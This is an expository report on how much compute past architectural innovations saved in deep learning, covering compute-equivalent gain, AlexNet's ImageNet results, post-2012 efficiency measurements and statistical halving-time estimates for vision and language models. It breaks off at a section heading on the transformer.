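# Measured efficiency gains from past architectural innovations in deep learning

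## What compute-equivalent gain measures and what would count as a step change

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer learns from examples by adjusting the parameters of a neural network, which is made of layers of simple mathematical functions. Language models and image classifiers built this way have improved since about 2012, partly because developers used far more computation for training and partly because researchers found methods that get more out of each unit of computation. How much the better methods contributed, and how gradually, matters for forecasting. If one new design once saved as much computation as many years of ordinary refinement, another might do the same with little warning. A sudden jump looks less likely if the savings came gradually.

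### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, researchers usually estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

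A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is its average penalty per token on held-out text, which it did not see in training. The penalty is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. Some authors instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

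No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can deduce the name a novelist is about to give a character. The loss that even a perfect model would have is called the irreducible loss, and it depends on the data, not on the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 1.9 for a standard collection of web text and lists other teams' fits, which range from 1.68 to 2.01.

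A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the rest of the loss shrinks as training grows. The usual form is a power law:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss, C the training compute, E the irreducible loss, A a constant and α the scaling exponent. In an invented example, E is 2, α is 0.1 and L is 4.00 at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 3.59, a hundred times to 3.26 and a thousand times to 3.00. Each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining reducible loss, L − E. Plotting L − E against C with both axes logarithmic gives a straight line with a slope of −α.

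### Four changes of method

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network with many layers, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest against programs that used hand-designed features. Computer-vision researchers soon switched to deep networks.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, was a turning point for language modelling. Until then the standard network was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time. In a transformer, every token can attend directly to earlier ones, and the network processes all the tokens of a passage at once during training, which suits parallel hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the drawback is that the work of comparing tokens grows with the square of the passage's length.

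A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and a router that sends each token through only a few of them, so a developer can add parameters without a matching rise in compute per token.

Compute-optimal scaling changes the training recipe without changing the architecture. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into model size, but in 2022 a DeepMind team found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

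### From a lower loss to a multiple of compute

A drop in loss is hard to judge by itself. On the invented curve, a new method that lowers the loss at 10²⁰ FLOP from 3.26 to 3.10 looks like a minor improvement, yet to get there with the old method a developer would have to quadruple the compute. Compute-equivalent gain is this multiple. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced it because scores on different tests have no common unit: ten per cent more correct answers in mathematics and ten per cent lower perplexity are not the same amount of progress. They applied it to techniques that developers add after the main training run, but the procedure works for any change of method:

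1. Train a model with the old method and compute C, dividing the budget optimally between size and data, and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the new method and the same compute C, and record its better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ with which the old method would reach that better performance.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

A compute-equivalent gain of 5 means that the old method needs five times as much compute to match the new method's performance. The old method is called the reference algorithm, and a gain means little without knowing which one was used. Performance can be measured as loss or as accuracy on a set of images, as long as both models are evaluated on the same test.

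Often nobody has trained an old-method model that performs exactly as well as the new one, so the data give only a bound on the gain. In one of Davidson and colleagues' cases, a 6-billion-parameter model drafted 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a trained "verifier" picked the best. Together they outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much training compute, so the gain is more than about 26.

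The first step requires optimal training, and the estimated gain can be wrong if a model falls short of this. The same paper's estimate of the gain from asking a model to reason step by step was too high because its large comparison model, PaLM-540B, had been trained on too little text for its size. The extra compute had therefore improved the model less than it should have. Any study that compares a carefully tuned new method with a neglected old one can overestimate the gain in this way. The shape of scaling laws magnifies the error, so that at an exponent of 0.1, a 7% error in the reducible loss becomes a factor-of-two error in compute.

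### Constant gains and growing gains

A single multiple can describe the gain only if the gain is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues drop that assumption and treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f(10²⁰) is 4, the new method needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the old method at 10²⁰ FLOP.

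Suppose that both methods follow power laws with the same irreducible loss, the old one with constant A₁ and exponent a, the new one with A₂ and b. Setting the two losses equal and solving for f gives

f(C) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

When the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is scale-independent, so a gain of 4 at 10¹⁸ FLOP is still 4 at 10²⁴ FLOP. On the logarithmic plot, the two lines are parallel, with the new one a fixed distance to the left of the old one.

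When the new method has the larger exponent, the lines diverge and the gain depends on scale. If the old curve keeps its exponent of 0.1, the new one has an exponent of 0.125, and they cross at 10¹⁸ FLOP, then the gain is 1 at the crossing, 2.5 when the old method uses 10²⁰ FLOP, and 10 when it uses 10²³. Below the crossing the new method is worse, and needs 2.5 times the compute to match an old model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues call such advances "compute-dependent", because they may do nothing or even harm in small models, and distinguish them from "compute-independent" ones. Gundlach and colleagues found diverging lines when they trained LSTMs and transformers side by side.

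When the gain varies with scale, it also depends on which method's compute is the starting point. The definition by Davidson and colleagues starts from the new method's compute, while the function f starts from the old method's. The two approaches agree when the lines are parallel, but for the diverging lines just described, the first gives about 18 at 10²³ FLOP and the second gives 10. Davidson and colleagues call the approaches equally valid but warn against mixing them.

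The choice of reference method also affects the measured rate of progress. Suppose a laboratory adopts the new method once, never changes it again, and quadruples its compute every year, close to the pace of 4.1 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. Its gain rises by 41% a year when measured against the old method but does not rise when measured against the new one.

### When the gain has no value

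Sometimes the old method cannot reach the new performance with any amount of compute, so C′ does not exist. For example, if a model sees only the previous two words, its loss levels off at the lowest value possible with that context, well above the irreducible loss of the text. A model that reads whole paragraphs soon achieves a lower loss. Calling the gain infinite would be misleading, because it would not show how large the improvement is.

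The measure runs into trouble well before that point. If the old method's loss levels off at 2.5 and approaches that floor with an exponent of 0.1, lowering it from 2.60 to 2.55 halves the remaining distance and takes about a thousand times more compute. The same small drop in the new model's loss would therefore raise its measured gain about a thousandfold.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar case in Minerva, a language model with extra training on carefully cleaned scientific papers. In a direct comparison with a larger model on a test of competition mathematics, the extra training was worth more than 67 times the compute. The estimate from a fitted line was 1,700 times, or 1,200,000 times when the model also took a majority vote among its own answers. They judged some of these fitted estimates implausibly high. A huge gain may therefore show mainly that extra compute did little for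 the old method on that particular test.

### A test for a step change

A gain of 30 sounds dramatic, but whether it is a step depends on how fast everything else was improving. If efficiency multiplies by a factor r every year, after t years it has multiplied by r to the power t. Setting that equal to the gain and solving for t gives

years of progress = log(gain) / log(yearly improvement)

A step change is a single innovation for which this number of years is large and which delivers its gain all at once. Researchers have no agreed threshold for "large", so reporting the number of years is more informative than calling an innovation a step change.

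Suppose efficiency in a hypothetical field rose 243-fold over five years, or threefold a year, and one innovation supplied a factor of 30. At threefold a year, a 30-fold gain equals 3.1 years of progress. But that rate includes the innovation itself. Without it, the remaining improvements multiply to 8.1 over five years, or about 1.5-fold a year, and the same gain equals eight years of progress. One could therefore call the innovation a fairly ordinary advance or a leap, depending on which rate one uses.

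Estimates for the real field differ by more than that. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all improvements in training methods and data together, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. A 30-fold gain equals about a year and a half of progress at the best guess, nearly five years at the low end of the range and less than eleven months at the high end.

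When a method's gain depends on scale, its benefit can arrive gradually even if the method itself appears in a single year. On the diverging lines above, the new method is eventually worth a factor of 18, but a field that quadruples its compute each year takes more than eight years to get from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. To test whether an advance was sudden, the relevant gain is therefore the gain at the scale of the largest training runs when developers adopted the method.

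A faster fall in loss over time does not by itself show that methods have improved, because bigger training runs or better data could also cause it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted OpenAI's published figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Telling the possible causes apart would require knowing how much compute was used to train each model.

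### What loss leaves out

Most studies of efficiency rely on loss from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and lead author of OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws, calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He says it is useful, for instance, in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The essay responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that developers agree on limits to how low their models' loss may go. Kaplan's main reservation is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

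Models with nearly the same loss can differ widely in capability. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan puts OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 at losses between 0.902 and 0.904, while their scores on a broad index of capabilities are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. For models with downloadable weights, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that capability at a constant loss has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier of such models. A compute-equivalent gain measured in loss can therefore be accurate about pretraining and still miss much of the recent improvement in capability.

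Loss also doesn't measure how likely a training run is to succeed. Gundlach and colleagues tested a newer way of normalising the signals inside a network and several learning-rate schedules; some of these changes saved little compute but made training noticeably more reliable. Neither loss nor a count of training FLOP includes the compute and memory needed to run the finished model. The verifier that was equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute uses about 200 times as much compute per answer, and a mixture-of-experts model must keep all its sub-networks in memory even though each token uses only a few.

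Finally, two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, tokenized the same way. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity.

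## Image recognition: contest records of 2012 and the compute savings that followed

The turn to deep networks produced the most famous jump of the four, in the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. In this public contest, held each year from 2010 to 2017, research teams entered programs that labelled photographs. Every team had the same training set of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each test image, and the organisers counted an error if none was right. Most figures below use this top-5 error. Under the stricter top-1 measure, only the program's first choice counts.

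### Three years of contest results

The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives an error rate of 28.2% for the best entry of 2010 and 25.8% for the best of 2011. In 2012, five of the six listed teams had best results between 26.2% and 34.5%. The sixth team, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, reached 16.4% with the network now known as AlexNet. Luck in the choice of test images cannot explain the gap, because when the organisers resampled the images, the 99.9% confidence interval was 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up.

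*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) gives AlexNet's winning error as 15.3%, the figure most later accounts repeat. The team also had an entry with a 16.4% error, which averaged the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest's images. The 15.3% entry averaged seven networks, some of them first trained on the Fall 2011 release of ImageNet, a far larger collection. The runner-up, at 26.2%, used no such extra data, so 16.4% is the fairer comparison. A single network had an error of 18.2% on the validation images, so averaging supplied about two points of AlexNet's ten-point lead.

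### AlexNet's lead in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies how AI may develop, included AlexNet in a wider search for discontinuities in the history of technology. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, published in 2020, concludes that AlexNet's improvement was not worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It estimates three, four or six years, depending on the scale used for the error.

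The best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years, or 2.9 years longer than it did. But percentage points are a poor scale, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore prefers to use the logarithm or the reciprocal of the error rate, and the jump looks larger on both scales.

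| Scale | Progress, 2010–11 | Progress, 2011–12 | Years' worth | Less the year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Natural logarithm of error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal of error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

These figures rest on little data, because the two earlier contests give only one yearly difference. The organisers also changed some categories between 2010 and 2011 and again before 2012. If the best programs had improved by 1.2 points in 2011 instead of 2.4, the result in percentage points would have been about twice as large. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous".

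The choice of baseline matters even more than the choice of scale. Hand-designed programs did not improve in 2012. Their best error rate was 26.2%, slightly worse than the year before. With these programs as the baseline, the field was improving by one percentage point a year from 2010 to 2012, and AlexNet's lead over the runner-up equalled about ten years of progress. The lead equalled 13 years on the logarithmic scale and 17 on the reciprocal scale. The same contest can support an answer of three years or 17, and a threshold of ten years falls between them.

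Changes to the categories, at least, did not cause the improvement. Krizhevsky and his co-authors also tested a network on the 2010 images, for which they had the correct labels. Its error was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 contest winner and 25.7% for the best result published between that contest and their paper.

Clarifai won the 2013 contest with an error of 11.7%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports winning errors of 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. AlexNet cut the winning error by 36% from the previous year, and the winners of the next three years cut it by 29%, 43% and 47%. The proportional gain in 2012 was therefore ordinary compared with the next three years, and it looks more like the start of a faster trend than an isolated leap. However, the later winners were also free to use more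 compute, and the contest did not record how much they used.

Five untrained volunteers did the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median error was 19%. AlexNet was the first entry to do better. Three years later, programs overtook the better of two trained annotators, whose error was 5.1%.

### Speech recognition in the same years

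Deep networks entered speech recognition at about the same time. The standard recogniser used a hidden Markov model to handle the order and timing of sounds, and a Gaussian mixture model to measure how well a few hundredths of a second of audio fitted each possible sound. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) reviewed results from groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM that kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the Gaussian mixture model with a deep network.

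Error rates fell on all five large tasks, but by very different amounts. On Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, the share of wrong words dropped from 27.4% to 18.5%, a reduction of about a third. It dropped from 16.0% to 12.3% on Google's voice input, from 52.3% to 47.6% on YouTube videos, and from 18.8% to only 17.5% on broadcast news. On Microsoft's Bing voice search, the share of sentences with an error fell from 36.2% to 30.4%.

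The review also reports that on Switchboard, a deep network trained on 309 hours of speech did as well as an older system trained on 2,000 hours, which also adapted to each speaker and made several passes over the recording. The deep network therefore matched the older method with less than a sixth of the data. This data-equivalent gain can't be converted into a compute-equivalent one without the training FLOP of both systems. The deep network probably took more compute per hour of speech, since Hinton and colleagues describe its training as a serious bottleneck even on graphics processors, which sped it up by one to two orders of magnitude.

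Another Switchboard comparison isolates the effect of depth. On a second test set, the older model had an error of 23.6%. A neural network with a single hidden layer had an error of 26.0%, which fell to 22.4% when it also received the neighbouring stretches of audio. A network with seven hidden layers and the same number of parameters reached 17.1%. Most of the improvement came with the extra layers, not with the switch to neural networks, which speech researchers had been trying for two decades.

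Deep networks had been doing well in speech recognition since 2009 on TIMIT, a small standard test. The best had an error rate of 20.5%, against 21.7% for the best older system in the review's comparison. The review has no yearly record like ImageNet's, so the improvement can't be expressed as years of progress. It does show that deep networks' success in 2012 was not peculiar to one image contest.

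### Why AlexNet has no compute-equivalent gain

Calculating AlexNet's compute-equivalent gain requires knowing how much more compute the 2011 winner would have needed to reach 16.4% error. None of the teams ran that experiment, and the design of the older programs makes it doubtful that any amount of compute would have been enough.

Those programs worked in stages. A fixed procedure such as SIFT first described small patches of the image by the directions in which brightness changed. A second procedure coded the patches, for example as a Fisher vector, which records how the patches in one image differ from a statistical model of typical patches. The program then pooled the codes into one long list of numbers, and a support vector machine, a comparatively simple classifier, learned from these lists to tell the categories apart. The winners of 2010 and 2011 both used this method, but they coded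 the patches and compressed the codes differently.

In such a pipeline, only the last stage learns from the labels. More compute would have allowed more kinds of feature and longer lists, which might have helped, since the Xerox team cut its error from 33.6% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. But more compute could not have supplied features that nobody had designed. In 2012 Xerox's error was 27.1%, and three other strong teams with similar pipelines had errors between 26.2% and 29.6%. Results would cluster like this if the pipelines were near the lowest error they could reach, but the evidence is weak because the categories changed and compute figures are missing. If that lowest error was above 16.4%, no amount of compute would have brought the pipelines to 16.4%, and the gain cannot be given a number, as with the language model that sees only two words.

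The closest thing to a published figure for AlexNet's own efficiency gain is a guess. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured the savings that came after AlexNet but left out AlexNet's own because it was harder to measure. They argue that the first system to achieve something new may embody a gain of 100 times or more. For example, scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing program, to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute. Neither figure is an estimate for image recognition.

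The missing experiment would also have to hold compute equal, which the contest did not do. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs) of a type sold for video games, each with 3 gigabytes of memory. It is a convolutional network, meaning that it applies the same small filters across the whole image. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that such networks had until then been "prohibitively expensive" for large numbers of high-resolution images. Some unknown part of AlexNet's lead may therefore come from using more computation than its rivals.

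Most earlier collections of labelled images held tens of thousands, far too few for AlexNet's 60 million parameters. The network tended to memorise its training images even with 1.2 million from ImageNet. The size of ImageNet helps to explain why the jump came in 2012 and not ten years earlier, but not why one team beat the others, since they all had the same images. Access to GPUs doesn't explain it either, because the University of Amsterdam had already used one to train a classifier for the 2011 contest. AlexNet's advantage was a method that could turn a large dataset and a great deal of GPU computation into better features, so the gain depended on scale.

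Much of that method was older than the 2012 contest. Raschka's *Machine Learning FAQ* lists convolutional networks that researchers trained on GPUs in 2006, 2009, 2010 and 2011. Dan Cireșan and colleagues trained the last of these, a year before AlexNet. The earlier versions were less flexible, and large deep networks did not appear in the ImageNet contest until 2012. The contest's record therefore shows several years of development as a single data point.

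Krizhevsky and colleagues also measured some of AlexNet's components separately, and the gains were modest even though the network's overall improvement was famously large. Spreading a larger network over two GPUs lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, normalising the signals between layers by another 1.2, and overlapping the regions that the network summarises by 0.3. A simpler activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) let a small test network reach a given training error in a sixth of the iterations. This resembles a compute-equivalent gain of six, but it covers only one component and was measured by training error on tiny images.

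### The compute needed to match AlexNet, 2012 to 2019

Measurement becomes easier after 2012 because AlexNet can serve as the reference. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how little compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They trained open-source versions of popular networks with nearly identical settings and counted the epochs, or passes through the training images, that each one needed to reach that accuracy. They then multiplied the epochs by the number of images and the FLOP per image to get the compute. The target was a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, which AlexNet achieved with their software. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%.

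By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, from roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to 6 × 10¹⁵. It halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware, would have yielded a factor of 11. Five networks in turn held the record for the lowest compute:

| Network | Year | Saving in epochs | Saving in FLOP per epoch | Total saving | Saving over previous record |
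|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× | 2.6× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× | 1.9× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× | 1.2× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× | 1.8× |

GoogLeNet made the largest single contribution, a 4.3-fold reduction in compute. No later reduction exceeded a factor of three. GoogLeNet needed 2.6 times as much compute per epoch as AlexNet (hence the 0.38), but only an eleventh as many epochs. Its reduction equals just under three years of progress at the average pace of the whole period, and just over three at the pace of the five years after GoogLeNet. It appeared two years after AlexNet, somewhat sooner than either pace would predict.

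Networks from families that did well in the contest did not always set records for reaching AlexNet's accuracy with the least compute. ResNet-50, from the family that won in 2015, needed about twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to reach that level. VGG-11, from the family that came second in 2014, needed 1.4 times as much as AlexNet itself. Large networks are most useful at accuracies well above AlexNet's, while the MobileNet and ShuffleNet designs are small and take little compute to run, so a low fixed target favors small networks. Hernandez and Brown also checked a higher target, ResNet-50's accuracy, and found that the compute needed to reach it fell tenfold in about four years, halving every 17 months. They were surprised that this pace was similar to the one for AlexNet's accuracy, since they had expected the pace to depend on the target.

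The factor of 44 is sensitive to details of training. AlexNet took 90 epochs to reach its final accuracy but was within half a point of it after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the measured saving would have been a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks' learning rate decline more smoothly, which often raised the measured saving two- to fourfold with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. Other choices lowered the measured saving. They did little to tune the newer networks to reach a low accuracy quickly, and their AlexNet probably started from better initial settings than the original.

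Hernandez and Brown did not divide the total compute savings among individual ideas. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors reported that it cut the compute needed to reach one accuracy level 14-fold, and ShuffleNet did not learn at all when Hernandez and Brown removed it. Shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to the target accuracy was alone enough to cut compute by a factor of 2.1. Because such gains may combine unpredictably, each row of the table is better read as the combined effect of several improvements than as the value of one architecture.

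Progress looks much faster when measured in dollars instead of FLOP. In the DawnBench competition, entrants cut the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. That drop also reflects cheaper cloud computing, faster chips and better use of them, which a FLOP count leaves out.

Hernandez and Brown also applied the method to translation, where the savings were larger and quicker. The transformer matched Seq2Seq, a 2014 LSTM system, at translating English into French with 61 times less compute (about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP against 4 × 10¹⁹). It matched GNMT, a stronger system that Google had built a year before the transformer, with nine times less compute (1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP against 1.4 × 10²⁰). The two savings differ because the first also includes everything translation researchers had learned between Seq2Seq and the transformer, and because the comparisons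 use different levels of translation quality.

### A statistical estimate from 124 networks

A fixed target uses only the few networks that set records. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted one formula to 124 published ImageNet models. They assumed that top-1 accuracy is the product of two terms, one for compute and one for data:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

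C = α₁ + α₂ × (year − 2012) + α₃ × log(compute)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. D has the same form as C, with the number of training images in place of compute. The α₂ term lets a later model get more out of the same computation. Because C adds the two contributions, a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, and methods halve the compute requirement every log(2) × α₃/α₂ years.

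The fit gives a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of four to 25 months. Over seven years, the central estimate compounds to a factor of about 670, far above Hernandez and Brown's 44, but the factor could be as small as ten or larger than ten million. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months is well within the interval, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

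Erdil and Besiroglu suggest two reasons why they found a faster pace than Hernandez and Brown. Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software, which gave those networks the benefit of later software improvements. AlexNet's accuracy is also an easy target by later standards. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the halving time is 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60%, 5.4 months for 84%, and three weeks for 88%. Early methods can barely reach 88% with any amount of compute, so newer methods get nearly all the credit.

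Erdil and Besiroglu's formula uses a constant yearly rate of progress, so their study cannot show whether progress came in steps. They chose a constant rate because they had too few models from the early years to estimate each year separately, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace really was constant. Like Hernandez and Brown, they start from AlexNet, so neither measurement includes the change of 2012.

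"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" divides the improvement between pairs of models among methods, compute and data. Because the split depends on the order in which the three are changed, the paper averages over all possible orders, which gives each factor's Shapley value. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, better methods accounted for 65% of the improvement and more compute for 35%. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger and later vision transformer, the shares were 42% for methods, 44% for compute and 15% for data. Methods seem to have mattered most in the early years, when researchers were getting large gains from similar amounts of compute.

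Gains in vision can also depend on scale. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and added modern techniques, which cut its error by more than half with no extra compute or data. A miniature vision transformer given the same compute as the 1989 network performed badly.

Researchers have since fitted similar formulas to language models, and they continued to use the fixed-target method after the ImageNet contest ended. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the method to check a statistical estimate, by looking for models that match an earlier level of general capability with less training compute. It measures capability with an estimated score instead of accuracy on one set of photographs.

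### Retraining old networks with new recipes

Comparisons of published networks usually mix the effects of architecture and training, because newer architectures come with newer training methods. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) separated the two by keeping the 2015 ResNet-50 architecture and changing only its training. With newer optimisation methods and heavier use of altered copies of the training images, it reached a top-1 accuracy of 80.4% without extra data, compared with about 76% under the older standard recipe. The new recipe also needed more compute, so the improvement is not purely a compute saving. Still, comparing a 2021 architecture with ResNet-50's old score credits the architecture with about four points that come from training.

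The same problem arose when transformers arrived in computer vision. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes the adoption of these networks as "a step change", in contrast to the gradual improvement of convolutional ones, and tests how much of the difference was due to the architecture. It modernises a convolutional network piece by piece, borrowing design choices from transformers but keeping only standard convolutional parts. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, competed well with transformers in accuracy and scalability. The paper lists differences in training procedure among the things that confused earlier comparisons.

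*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transformers pull ahead of convolutional networks on very large datasets, as many researchers believed. The team at Google DeepMind trained NFNets, a family of purely convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. Loss fell along a power law over this 275-fold range of compute. After further training on ImageNet, the networks matched the published accuracy of vision transformers trained with comparable compute, and the best reached 90.4%. By this measure, the compute-equivalent gain of the vision transformer over a good convolutional network is close to one. However, Smith and colleagues compared their networks with results other teams had reported, rather than training both kinds side by side.

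Combining convolution and attention may shorten training. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports that a hybrid of the two almost matched the best NFNet result on a collection of 300 million images, with half the training time. A twofold gain takes 16 months at Hernandez and Brown's rate of progress and nine months at Erdil and Besiroglu's.

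## Statistical estimates from published language models

Erdil and Besiroglu next applied their method to language models as part of a larger team. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of around two to 22 months. The paper also estimates the gains from two of the four changes of method, the transformer and compute-optimal scaling. Later authors often quote these numbers without stating the assumptions behind them.

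### From published scores to a halving time

The team gathered results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. Each result was a perplexity on one of three standard text datasets: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both drawn from Wikipedia, or Penn Treebank, drawn mostly from newspaper articles. For 231 models, they also knew the publication date, parameter count and training set size. They removed about 50 more models by keeping at most three from any one paper.

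They started from a scaling law that separates model size from data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training set and E the irreducible loss, while A, B, α and β are constants. The second term is the loss due to a model that is too small, and the third is the loss due to too little data. To represent progress, the team multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so that a 2020 model counts as larger and better supplied with data than an identical model from 2015. If the factors grow at rates g_N and g_D a year, and compute is about 6ND, then

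halving time = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

Each rate is how fast a term shrinks per year, with size and data held constant, divided by that term's exponent. In the preferred version of the formula, the data term shrinks by 0.038 a year and β is 0.030, so g_D is about 1.27. The same calculation for parameters gives almost zero. The total is about 1.25, so the halving time is 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data, the median halving time was 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

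Dividing by such a small exponent makes the result sensitive to the exponent's exact value. If β were 0.05, the top of its confidence interval, and nothing else changed, the halving time would be 11 months. Defining D as the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats, instead of the size of the training set lowered the median to 3.0 months. Anson Ho, the lead author, later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data to parameters, although the total was more stable.

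The team tried about 90 combinations of formula and fitting settings, and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. Several combinations did about equally well. Pooling the estimates from different formulas gave a median of 7.5 months and a range of 1.7 to 22.5 months, which was published as "around 2 to 22 months".

That range is wider than the main range in Ho and colleagues' March 2024 preprint, a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months based on their preferred formula alone. For the final version, they corrected errors in the data and pooled the estimates differently, using one version of each formula instead of the ten best-predicting combinations, which could include the same formula several times. The extra width therefore reflects disagreement between reasonable formulas that the earlier range left out.

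The total of 22,000 is extrapolated from the halving time of 7.5 months. The earliest model with known training compute dates from 2014, and the nine years from then to 2023 contain 14.4 halving periods, so the total is two to the power 14.4, or about 22,000. Later papers sometimes give the period as 2012 to 2023, but 11 years at that pace would multiply efficiency by about 200,000. With a halving time of 22 months, the nine-year total would be only 30. With a halving time of two months, it would exceed ten quadrillion, though Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end of their range.

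They also point out that no comparison in their data shows a 22,000-fold saving, or even a 10,000-fold one. When they looked directly for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute, as Hernandez and Brown had done with AlexNet, progress was slower than in the main fit. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, halved every 11.7 months, and for ALiBi, a later model, every 16.6 months. Over nine years, those rates would give savings of about 600-fold and 90-fold. The team put little weight on this check because it uses few models and depends on the chosen target, but it shows how much of the 22,000-fold estimate comes from the formula.

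### The transformer: two years of progress, not a factor of 60

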